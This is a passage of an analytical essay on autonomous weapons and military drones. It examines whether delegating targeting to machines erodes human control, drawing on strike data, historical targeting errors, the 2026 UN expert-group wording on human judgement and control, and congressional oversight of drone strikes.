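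If commanders instead chose a low confidence threshold, they may have had a good deal of control. They would have decided in advance how much risk of error to accept, much as a commander does when she sets the confidence level a drone must reach before it attacks. It would then be a mistake to blame any wrongful deaths on a loss of control to a machine. The commanders would have known that a lower threshold meant more mistakes, and would have to answer for choosing it.

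In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a news report, write that it got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and that AI was key to how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Before that war, an American unit using Maven with twenty people had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

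These gains in speed and staffing are impressive, and a commander who can strike a missile launcher before it moves has more power over what happens. But the figures don't measure how many of the targets were the right ones. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, cites press reports that have linked military AI to serious harm to civilians in both Iran and Gaza, but offers no evidence of its own. Even if the harm is beyond doubt, attributing it to the software would require showing that people without it would have chosen better targets or made fewer strikes.

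### Errors under direct control

People also attack the wrong targets when no automated system is involved. On 14 April 1994, American F-15 fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down. The attack killed all 26 people on board, including American, French, British and Turkish commanders and Kurdish personnel.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a Technology and Society essay by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, uses this case to question the value of human control. The fighter pilots identified the helicopters and fired at them, so human control was about as direct as it can be. A controller aboard a radar aircraft monitoring the area had given the Black Hawks permission to enter, but another controller on board, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know this. One government investigation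 found 130 human errors that helped cause the incident.

This supports Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between control and controlling, because everybody involved was steering, watching or deciding, and nobody wanted the result. But their commanders had delegated the patrol to the pilots and the job of tracking aircraft to the controllers, and that delegation failed too. So this isn't quite a case of direct control failing where delegation would have succeeded.

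The essay's other example distinguishes guiding a weapon from choosing its target. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign in Yugoslavia, an American aircraft dropped a GPS-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than twenty people. The planners had meant to hit a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and reviewers didn't catch the mistake.

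The bomb's guidance worked, so a more accurate bomb would also have hit the embassy. The planners weren't short of time either, since teams normally spend days or weeks preparing such a strike. That planners can get even the most basic limit, the location, wrong is a problem for the view that advance limits can keep a weapon under control.

The essay concludes that people exercise poor control under time pressure, and that human control is most meaningful when people decide beforehand what to attack and under what conditions. It says the Tomahawk cruise missile, which can hit a well-mapped building from over 1,000 miles away, is much more accurate than pilots. But it strongly criticises software that has to recognise moving targets, and would allow autonomous weapons to attack them only if rigorous tests showed that the weapons did significantly better than people in similar circumstances.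 Image recognition has improved since 2019, but this standard still seems sensible. The record lacks the comparison with people that it requires.

### Counting wrongful strikes

To find out whether autonomy makes wrongful strikes more or less common, researchers would have to compare attacks with and without it under similar conditions, and record what each weapon hit as well as whether it succeeded. The Ukrainian figures come closest, but they include only successes. The experiments measured mistakes, but used pictures of aircraft or a replica of a targeting system. The accidents in Iraq and Belgrade were real mistakes, but there is no count of correct strikes to compare them with.

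The comparison would need many strikes, because wrongful ones are presumably rare. If piloted drones hit the wrong target in 1 per cent of strikes and autonomous drones did so in 2 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 strikes of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. The Ukrainian trial of September 2026 involved at most 21 attempts. Even if the setting had been realistic and no attempt had endangered a bystander, the true rate of endangering bystanders could still have been as high as 13 per cent.

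Armies also don't use the two kinds of drone in the same places. They send autonomous ones where jamming is heavy, which tends to be near valuable military equipment, and may use piloted ones where civilians are still present. If so, a simple comparison of the two could make autonomy look safer than it is. It could make autonomy look more dangerous than it is if armies sent autonomous drones deep behind the front, where military lorries share the roads with ordinary traffic.

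It also matters whether one counts mistakes per hit or in total. If 15 of every 100 piloted drones hit something and 4 per cent of those hits are mistaken, 100 drones cause 0.6 mistaken hits. If 75 of every 100 autonomous drones hit something and only 2 per cent of those hits are mistaken, 100 drones cause 1.5. Each autonomous hit is more likely to be one the commander wanted, but more people die by mistake unless she launches fewer drones.

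Investigators would also have to establish who died. Estimates of civilian deaths in the American strikes that Di Nucci discusses differ more than tenfold, even though crews had watched many of those targets on camera and the government had years to investigate. Investigators will find it harder to learn what a drone hit if the drone lost its radio link a kilometre before impact and destroyed its camera when it exploded.

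The number of launches is no longer an obstacle to the comparison. The 10,000 Hornets Ukraine launched in three months would be more than enough for one side of it, if Ukrainian forces recorded what each drone hit and let outsiders check the records.

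## Whether delegating small tasks leads to delegating the decision to kill

The pilot of a Ukrainian FPV drone still chooses its target, even when software steers the last kilometre. Some critics expect armies that have delegated steering to go on to delegate the search for targets, and then the choice of whom to attack, until people have lost control over decisions about life and death.

In his 2016 essay, Di Nucci describes two forms of this fear. People may judge that the short-term gains from delegating outweigh a long-term loss of control, or the gains may lead them to delegate more than they ever intended. He thinks the fear rests on a mistake about control. But an army could gain control by delegating the steering of its drones and lose control by delegating the choice of target, so it still matters how likely delegating the steering is to lead to delegating the choice of target.

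### What each version must show

In the first version, a defence minister foresees that her army will depend on its drones in ten years, but she buys them anyway because she is losing a war now. A critic who objects has to show that she has judged badly, perhaps because her successors will bear the loss of control. If her country won't survive without the drones, buying them is sensible.

The second version also requires that each step makes the next more likely, that nothing can stop people along the way, and that they would have refused the final arrangement if offered it at the start. Otherwise, they have only gradually come to accept something they approve of, as passengers did with lifts that have no attendant.

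A long chain of steps can be unlikely even when each step is likely, as some invented numbers show. If four steps separate automatic steering from the choice of target, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of going all the way is only about 41 per cent. But armies get more than one chance. If an army has a 10 per cent chance each year of taking the last step and never goes back, the chance that it will have done so within twenty years is 88 per cent. If it also has a 10 per cent chance each year of reversing that step, the chance that its machines are choosing targets after twenty years falls to 49 per cent. Cases in which armies took a function back from machines therefore matter as much as cases in which they gave them one.

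The slide from delegating small tasks to delegating the decision to kill also requires that the reason for delegating one task apply to the next. Jamming, for example, is an excellent reason to let software steer a drone, but it isn't always a reason to let it choose the target.

### Jamming and speed

How strongly jamming pushes an army to let drones choose their own targets depends on how much ground the jammers cover. If they cover only the ground around a vehicle, as Russian ones often do, the pilot can still choose the target and lock the drone onto it from outside the jammed area. If they cover the whole area the drone has to search, the pilot can't see what it has found. The army must then let the drone choose, find another way to attack, or give up the mission.

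Jamming can also lead armies to protect the pilot's link instead of delegating more to the drone. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without radio. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but it leaves the pilot in control until impact.

Speed is a stronger reason to delegate selection, but only against some targets. At the talks that ended on 4 September 2026, Singapore gave the example of air defence, according to an unofficial United Nations (2026) transcript. Singapore doubted that a person could intervene meaningfully when incoming threats may arrive within seconds. A lorry parked under trees doesn't require such a fast decision.

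Navies have let machines select and fire at incoming threats for decades. According to a United States submission to the United Nations, the country's definition of an autonomous weapon is meant to cover Aegis and the Phalanx gun, which the submission says armed forces have used "for decades without controversy". Aegis did cause controversy when the Vincennes shot down an airliner, although the crew rather than the machine had misidentified the aircraft. Still, the long history of these defences is evidence against a simple slippery slope, because navies accepted automatic fire against missiles without, as far as is publicly known, going on to let ships' computers select people as targets.

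### Too many drones for the people available

A shortage of operators seems to me a more serious pressure, because it can weaken human control without anyone deciding to remove it.

 Suppose each drone finds six objects an hour that might be targets, and one operator has to approve or reject every attack.

| Drones per operator | Requests an hour | Time for each request |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 | 10 minutes |
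| 10 | 60 | 1 minute |
| 30 | 180 | 20 seconds |
| 100 | 600 | 6 seconds |

With 30 drones, the operator has 20 seconds for each request, which is how long some press reports said it took to approve one of Lavender's suggestions. With 100, she has time to do little more than press the button. The army has kept a human in the loop throughout, and all it has done is buy drones faster than it trained people. If she almost never refuses a request, a staff officer may ask why the drones have to wait for her. This fits the second version of the slope well, since the result can come about without anyone having wanted it.

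An army can avoid this by launching fewer drones or by limiting how many attacks they may make before a person authorises more. In the same session, Norway called such a limit a very practical way to keep a weapon's results in line with what its commander intended. The chair's latest draft had dropped the explicit reference to the number of engagements, and Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

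### Rivalry

Two armies may both think it better for neither to let drones choose targets than for both to. But each would most like to be the only one with such drones, and most fears that only the enemy will have them. So each army does better by delegating, whatever the enemy does, and both end up worse off than if neither had delegated.

Neither of Di Nucci's versions quite describes this. Both governments foresee the loss of control and neither thinks the exchange worthwhile, but each would be worse off refusing alone. An agreement could help both if each could check that the other was keeping it. That is difficult when a permitted attack may differ from a forbidden one only in a setting that a commander entered the night before.

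Rivalry can also spread the weapons. In the preamble to resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly mentions proliferation to armed groups that no state controls, as well as a lower threshold for conflict. It also acknowledges that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances, so a government might join the arms race partly for humane reasons.

### The order in which machines gained these functions

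Automatic homing is much older than the present dispute. The American think tank CNAS (2021) dates the first combat use of the heat-seeking AIM-9 missile to 1958. Laser-guided weapons followed in Vietnam, and GPS-guided missiles and bombs in the Gulf War of 1991. CNAS also describes a weapon that falls between homing in on a chosen target and choosing targets freely. American engineers designed the ATACMS missile to carry six smaller munitions up to 190 miles to a group of targets that people had selected, where each munition would pick its own armoured vehicle.

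| Date | System | What the machine does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | AIM-9 missile | Homes on a target after launch | Used in combat |
| 1983 | Aegis | Can select and fire at threats while a crew supervises | In service |
| Early 1990s | Harpy | Searches for, selects and attacks radars | In service |
| 1991 | GPS-guided missiles and bombs | Navigate to a set location | Used in combat |
| 2024 | Ukraine's AI-enhanced FPV drones | Fly the final approach to a target the pilot chose | Ukraine began buying 10,000 |
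| February 2025 | Russian V2U | Reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets under jamming | Deployed, with little public evidence of how it behaves |
| June 2025 | Operation Spiderweb drones | Identify and rank targets, and correct their course without radio | Used in combat, with people choosing the targets |
| 2026 | Hornet | Can detect, track and engage targets | Used in large numbers, but Ukraine says a human decides to strike |
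| No fielding date | CODE | Searches as a group under one person | Research programme |

The choice of target comes early in this list, with the Harpy, but it should come near the end if armies delegated step by step. The armed Predator appeared about a decade later and had a crew to choose its targets, so armies could evidently use a machine that selected its own targets and still build others that didn't.

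A defender of the slippery-slope argument could say that delegation spreads from one kind of target to another. A radar can be detected by its transmissions, and few civilian objects resemble an air-defence radar. Lorries are harder to classify, and people are harder still. The V2U and the Hornet would fit this pattern if they choose which vehicles to attack without a human, but there is little evidence that either does. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) cautions that public information doesn't always establish how far people took part in a particular attack. This lack of information also makes it hard to prove that an army has not delegated the decision to kill.

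Whether Hornets operate as a group is uncertain for a different reason. They do so only if they share information or divide the targets among themselves. Ukraine may launch hundreds towards one area, but the number alone wouldn't show that they do either.

### Functions withheld and taken back

The Brimstone missile is a good counterexample to the claim that delegating small tasks inevitably leads to delegating the decision to kill, because the Royal Air Force asked for a change that let a person choose the target. The operators of the Spiderweb drones also kept the final choice of target.

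But an army can order its operators not to use a function that the machine still has. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement on autonomous weapons, describes a missile that can recognise and attack enemy tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator identifies a particular tank and fires at it, but the same missile is autonomous if she sends it to loiter over an area and find a tank itself.

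This makes the last step look small. An army that has bought the missile for the first use already has the hardware for the second, and a commander only has to give a different order. A commander under pressure might give that order once, in an emergency, and find it easier to give the next time.

She could also reverse the order the next morning, so the step isn't permanent just because it is small. It is more likely to become permanent if the army cuts the staff who used to choose targets, or if they lose the skill through lack of practice. The Royal Air Force could return the choice of target to people because it still had people trained to choose targets.

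### The American directive

The main American check is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The legal scholar Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a person must make any assessment it reserves for the operator.

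The directive's two rounds of senior review are a sensible answer to the second version of the slope, because an army can't easily drift into adopting a weapon that officials must approve twice. They do less against the first version, because officials may understand the long-term risk and still decide the military gain is worth it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, when short-term gains are likely to seem most important.

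The American missile example shows another limit of the reviews. They take place before development and before fielding, but a commander can change a missile's category by using it differently. She would presumably break the rules if the Pentagon had approved the missile only for semi-autonomous use, but the change would be less noticeable because no engineer or buyer would have to do anything new.

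The White House's 2026 order to review the directive within 90 days doesn't itself let commanders delegate anything more. The review may lead to looser rules, tighter rules or no change.

### What states agreed in September 2026

The main international forum on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Existing law governs autonomous weapons, but the convention has no protocol specifically about them. A group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on possible elements for an instrument. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

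Paragraph 25 describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record that whether a system counts depends on what it "is capable of" doing, regardless of what its designers built it for. According to the United Nations transcript, the group had considered tests based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but hadn't adopted them. The American definition depends instead on what people are using the machine to do.

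A test based on a weapon's capabilities could cover the tank-hunting missile before any commander sends it to find its own target. That would help against a gradual slide, because the rules would apply while people were still choosing the targets. But the paragraph apparently allows weapons that attack a specific group of targets chosen by people, so a commander's order may still affect whether the rules cover the missile.

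The wording of paragraph 36, which deals with control, had been in dispute for some time. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before a system selects its target. The expert group's draft that December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the end of the September talks, states were referring to "control and human judgement" instead.

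The change moved the word "human" away from "control". Israel supported this because it thought the older phrase could lead people to expect continuing human control while a weapon operates. It said people could also exercise judgement when they design the weapon, plan the mission and decide to activate the weapon. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs.

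Pakistan objected that the new phrase could suggest that a machine might control itself. It argued that control is as human as judgement because people set the area, the duration and the kind of target. Human Rights Watch (2026) also asked for "human" to accompany both "judgement" and "control". Greece preferred the older phrase but accepted the new one because the draft went on to say that human beings exercise the control.

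### The kind of control this wording permits

Few of the states in this exchange demanded direct control of a weapon throughout its flight. The ICRC said that the law of war doesn't necessarily require this, but that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Canada thought they could do so directly or indirectly, before or during an attack.

The harder disagreement was about what a commander must be able to do after launch. Under the chair's draft, people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that using the weapon will be lawful. Norway worried that this wording made it enough to decide before activation. It proposed that people remain able to act on their judgements while the system operates, including when changed circumstances require them to reconsider.

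Singapore considered a similar Irish proposal unworkable for air defence, since nobody can step in during the last few seconds. Norway replied that its wording didn't require constant control, only that a person be able to apply her judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires her to make it. This seems a fair reply for long missions, but it doesn't entirely remove Singapore's difficulty, because someone still has to decide when the law requires a new judgement and when it is too late for one.

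Pakistan explained what was at stake by distinguishing a commander's care from her capacity to act. She may plan carefully and honestly conclude that her drone will obey the law, but be unable to stop it when refugees appear. Wood might say that she had meaningful control because she set sensible limits. Under Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's 2014 test, she would not control the drone, because she has no shut-down button.

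Türkiye put a permissive reading on record before the adoption. It said references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and shouldn't be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand.

Read this way, the phrase allows a commander to exercise control by setting limits in advance that make the result likely to match what she intends, even if she can't intervene later. Norway's proposal would have required more responsiveness, because she would need some way to act on a reason that arose after launch. The words "control and human judgement" exclude a weapon over which people exercise neither, but states can accept those words and still disagree about whether anyone must be able to call the weapon back.

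The wording has moved in the direction critics of delegation feared. Moyes asked in 2013 for meaningful human control over individual attacks. By September 2026, Norway was calling even "human judgement and control" a major concession, then said it could consider reversing the words if the rest of the text was strong enough. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event that week on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". Panama said that states had set up the expert group to prevent these weapons, and that armed forces were now using them.

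This looks rather like the second version of the slope, though in diplomacy and not yet on the battlefield. But part of the change may have removed an ambiguity, since many supporters of human control never meant that someone must steer a weapon continuously. Russia and the United States also joined the consensus on the weaker wording, which they had not done for the stronger wording. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the report's affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, though it said that those two states and others had weakened the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

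### Two more years

The expert report then went to the convention's review conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief said the path to such a treaty was "still open", but the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

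The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations wouldn't accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries favoured binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. By the middle of the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Because the procedure required consensus, even a large majority couldn't impose a treaty on the rest.

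Russia had told the September preparatory meeting that it saw big advantages in autonomous weapons and no convincing case for new restrictions. It still called human control important, but wanted each state to decide its form. This is closer to the first version of the slope than to drift, because Russia was openly defending the gains. A critic has to argue that Russia misjudges those gains or that they will harm its rivals.

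The experts could still recommend a binding protocol that limits targets, duration and the number of attacks, and requires some means of stopping a weapon. Meanwhile, armed forces will keep buying drones and training crews. If Ukraine kept deploying Hornets at the reported rate of 10,000 every three months, it would deploy another 80,000 before the mandate ends, whether a person or the software chooses each target.

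## Who gains control and who loses it

At the September talks, states argued mostly about what a commander must be able to do. Di Nucci's thesis also concerns the commander, as the person who delegates. But a drone strike also involves the head of government who authorises it, the operator, the legislature, the public, and the people under the drone. One of them can gain control while another loses it.

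### The parties to a strike

On 3 January 2020, an American Reaper drone fired two missiles at a car near Baghdad airport and killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and nine other people. President Trump had authorised the attack, and operators in the United States launched the missiles remotely. In *Moralities of Drone Violence*, Enemark (2023) points out that it is still unclear whether the operators thought they were fighting a war, preventing a crime or punishing one.

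This arrangement gave the president a good deal of control. He could have a particular man killed in another country without putting a pilot in danger. The operators controlled the missiles directly, but they presumably had little say in choosing the targets.

Remote video can also let a senior commander take back decisions she used to delegate. If a pilot is alone over a target, his commander may know only what he tells her by radio. A remote crew's video can go to her screen as well as theirs, so she can order them to wait until a child has left the courtyard, or to fire now. This gives her more direct control over the attack and the crew less. It doesn't necessarily produce better results. Moltke warned against commanders who take over other people's work, and a general isn't attending to the rest of the war while she watches a single attack.

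An autonomous weapon may have no crew to overrule, and the operator's role can end at launch. The commander sets the limits, and the developers have already decided how the software distinguishes one vehicle from another. A president can still order or forbid the mission, but he may be authorising attacks on a class of targets rather than on a person he has named.

The people under the drone haven't delegated anything. Any control they have comes from being able to avoid an attack, stop it by surrendering, or get redress afterwards. Airwars' *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016) includes the case of Tariq Khan, a 16-year-old from North Waziristan, Pakistan, who told a campaigner that he saw 10 or 15 drones a day and couldn't sleep. Days later, in October 2011, a strike killed him and his cousin in their car. An anonymous American official said the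 people in the car were militants.

Some American attacks were "signature strikes", which target people whose behaviour fits a pattern, even if the attackers don't know who they are. A villager who doesn't know the pattern can't know what to avoid doing. An autonomous weapon might be an improvement if it attacked only tanks and the villagers knew this, because they could stay away from tanks. But the villagers would be no better off if its software had learned to recognise fighters by features that nobody outside the army knew about.

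Redress is also hard to get. A strike in Yemen in August 2012 killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, a cleric who had preached against al-Qaida. His family offered to drop their lawsuits in return for an apology, but the US Department of Justice refused.

| Party | Remotely piloted strike | Autonomous strike |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Can approve a named target | Can approve a mission and a class of targets |
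| Commander | Can watch and direct the crew | Sets limits, and can recall the weapon only if it has a working link |
| Operator | Flies and fires, perhaps under close supervision | Prepares and launches, and may supervise |
| Legislature | Can restrain the government if it has the information and the legal power | The same, but may not know how the weapon chose its target |
| Public | Can vote on what it knows | The same, with perhaps less to go on |
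| People under the drone | Can surrender if the crew notice and hold fire | Can surrender only if the software or a supervisor recognises it |

### Strikes that might not otherwise happen

Di Nucci's own objection to drones is that they make killing politically easier. To support it, he cites in the GAEI essay a May 2013 speech in which President Obama warned that crewed operations could make Americans look like an occupying army and set off an international crisis. Di Nucci infers that drones let a president do things that would otherwise be much harder. He thinks many of the people the United States killed in drone strikes would have survived if the country had not had armed drones.

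His figures for those deaths come from ODNI's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016), a three-page release from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. It reports that 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants.

The release doesn't specify what carried out the strikes. According to Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016), the figures cover special operations raids as well as attacks by drones and crewed aircraft. We therefore can't use them to work out how many people drones killed, let alone how many of those people would have lived if the United States had had no drones.

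His outside estimate of up to 800 civilian deaths probably comes from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which counted between 380 and 801 from 2009 to 2015. ODNI acknowledged outside estimates ranging from 200 to slightly over 900, and suggested that some of them counted combatants as civilians. The government and the Bureau differed less on total deaths, including combatants. The government's figures imply at least 2,436 and the Bureau recorded at least 2,753, or 13 per cent more, whereas the Bureau's lowest civilian count is six times the government's.

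Even when people chose the targets, some strikes killed people the government did not intend to kill. In one strike in Pakistan, the United States destroyed a house without knowing that al-Qaida was holding two hostages there, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The operators presumably hit the building they were aiming at. Measured by match, the government controlled which building it destroyed but not who died in it, though a crewed aircraft acting on the same intelligence would have done no better.

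In his 2017 article, Di Nucci considers whether making war easier is always bad. Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu argue that it isn't, because drones could make governments more willing to stop atrocities abroad. They give the example of the Clinton administration, which stayed out of Rwanda for fear of losing soldiers. Di Nucci accepts this possible benefit but asks whether it would make up for the other wars that drones might encourage.

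He also doubts that saving soldiers' lives is the reason drones make war easier. Foreign governments may find drones more acceptable than troops, journalists find drone operations harder to report on, and some of the procedures and laws that apply to other operations don't apply to them. If these are the real reasons, governments might fight more wars with drones even if more of their own citizens died as a result, for instance because the wars provoked terrorism. He calls this the worst possible outcome, and admits he has no evidence for it.

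### Public support for using force

Experiments suggest that soldiers' safety matters more to the public than Di Nucci's article allows. In an early experiment described in Lawfare, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh recruited 1,248 Americans online and randomly assigned each to read a version of a hypothetical news story. Walsh reported in The American Prospect that support for using force fell when military casualties were expected and rose noticeably when drones replaced soldiers to avoid those casualties. Expected civilian casualties lowered support most. He warned that the participants weren't a random sample of the public.

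The dissertation *Prone to Drone* similarly reports experiments in which people saw drones as less risky than ground forces and were therefore more willing to support force. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) reports a larger series of survey experiments and describes the effects as "important but nuanced".

Comparing drones with ground troops may overstate what drones change. A government without drones could often send jets or cruise missiles, which also put few of its people at risk. Di Nucci was also writing about why leaders go to war, which a survey of citizens doesn't directly test. Still, if voters punish leaders for soldiers' deaths, leaders have a reason to care about their safety, even when they give other reasons in speeches.

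The result on civilian casualties makes the dispute over the death toll more important. If civilian deaths would turn people against a campaign, their support may depend on whether they believe the government's figure or one six times higher.

Support for autonomous weapons also depends on how people expect armies to use them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, includes an American experiment from 2015. Support was 41 per cent when the researchers described the weapons as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61 per cent when they described them as more effective and as protecting American soldiers. The second description changed two things, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from protecting soldiers.

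In another survey from 2015, 71 per cent of respondents preferred their country to use remotely operated weapons rather than autonomous ones, though some may still have accepted autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country, but average support for it fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom. Removing human oversight reduced support more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones. These results suggest that voters might restrain a government that let drones choose whom to kill, though people in most of the nine countries don't seem firmly opposed.

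### Congress and the boat strikes

Since September 2025, the United States has been attacking boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific that it accuses of smuggling drugs. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to tell Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities", and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises the fighting. The Trump administration reported the first strike to Congress, but as the 60 days ran out it argued that the limit didn't apply.

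The Trump administration's argument about the War Powers Resolution depended largely on drones. According to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, an anonymous official said that the law concerned "placing U.S. service-members in harm’s way". Drones launched from distant ships carried out most of the strikes, so nobody on the targeted boats could endanger an American. The Obama administration made a similar argument about Libya in 2011, but it also relied on the mission's limited nature and the low risk of escalation.

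There are good reasons to reject this reading. The law's drafters chose "hostilities" because they thought it broader than "armed conflict", and the administration claimed to be in an armed conflict with the smugglers. Presidents of both parties had reported missile strikes as hostilities when their own forces were in little danger. The campaign group FCNL (2026) adds that in 2020 Congress passed a resolution treating the drone strike on Soleimani as hostilities.

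The argument changes what Congress has to do to end a campaign. When the 60-day limit applies, the attacks must stop unless both houses vote to let them continue. Otherwise, opponents have to pass a law to stop them, which takes two-thirds of each house if the president vetoes it.

They haven't come close to that. In October 2025, the Senate voted 51 to 48 against taking up a measure to stop the boat strikes, according to MS NOW's *Republicans reject effort to curb Trump’s military strikes in international waters*. In January 2026, after American forces had entered Venezuela and seized its president, senators voted 52 to 47 to advance limits on further action there. CBS News' *Senate advances war powers resolution to limit further Trump strikes on Venezuela* quotes Susan Collins, a Republican who hadn't supported the October measure, on the possibility of "boots on the ground". This fits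 the idea that risk to soldiers makes legislators more careful, but seizing a head of state differs from bombing a boat in many other ways. The effort still failed, with the vice-president breaking a 50–50 tie in the Senate and the House splitting 215 to 215, according to Common Dreams' *House Republicans Defeat Another Venezuela War Powers Resolution by 'Tightest Margin'*.

By September 2026, the boat strikes had killed at least 227 people, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution* (2026). The resolution was a new attempt to end the strikes, and its four sponsors complained that the administration wasn't meaningfully informing Congress. That December, the retired Coast Guard admiral Bert argued in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026) that a unified Congress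 could still end the strikes through the defence authorisation act.

Autonomous weapons could make oversight harder still. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues that Congress would face both the secrecy of military operations and the opacity of the software. Legislators might not know how much autonomy a weapon had, why it failed or whether it contributed to civilian deaths, and so might not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks proposes a law that would restrict high-risk systems and require the government to notify Congress of certain decisions, much as the War Powers Resolution does. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), Patel supports more reporting but argues that notification works best for separate, identifiable actions, while a system that helps to run a battle may operate continuously. Congress would have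 to decide which of the system's countless outputs should be reported.

### Whether this is a problem of control

Di Nucci's essay uses "we" both for those who fear losing control over violence and for those who gain control by delegating to drones. But the people who fear drones are largely members of the public, while presidents and commanders do the delegating. Whether the problem with drones has "nothing to do with philosophical issues of control", as Di Nucci writes, therefore depends on whose control he means.

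Di Nucci would probably answer that a public that tolerates drone strikes hasn't lost control of its government. Voters can still throw a president out, but they have no reason to if they don't object to the strikes. They are like Frankfurt's driver, who doesn't brake because he is happy with the car's speed. Di Nucci could add that since voters delegate to the president, they gain control when the president does.

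This is a good answer for voters who know what their government is doing and approve of it. They have become more willing to allow force, but are still just as able to restrain it. The answer doesn't work for voters who don't know about the civilian deaths but would object if they did, because they don't know they have a reason to restrain their government.

The argument also doesn't work for a legislature whose consent the government no longer seeks. In Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's example of the office lights, the staff have control because they can vote to remove the lights at a later meeting. The 60-day limit is like a rule that the lights are removed unless the staff vote to keep them, while the administration's reading is like a rule that the lights stay unless perhaps two-thirds vote to remove them. Under the second rule, the staff still have some control, but clearly less than under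 the first.

Di Nucci's 2017 article makes his earlier claim harder to defend. He argues there that drones make war easier, partly because the media struggle to cover them and because they escape some laws and procedures. Both reduce other people's power to restrain a government.

Di Nucci's best reply is that drones aren't to blame. Nixon bombed Cambodia without them, and Clinton fired cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. The argument that nobody on the attacking side is in danger would apply to any long-range weapon. This seems largely right as history, and it means that banning drones wouldn't restore Congress's control. But Di Nucci also believes that many people would still be alive if the United States had lacked armed drones, so he can't easily say that drones make little difference to what a president can do unchecked.

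He could still argue that a president who uses drones gains control over his missions. Part of that gain comes from needing fewer people's cooperation. Walsh and Schulzke point out that drones reduce the need for large bases near the fighting, which makes the president less dependent on allies who may demand concessions in return. He also needs fewer pilots to risk their lives and, if his lawyers are right, doesn't need a vote in Congress to continue after 60 days.
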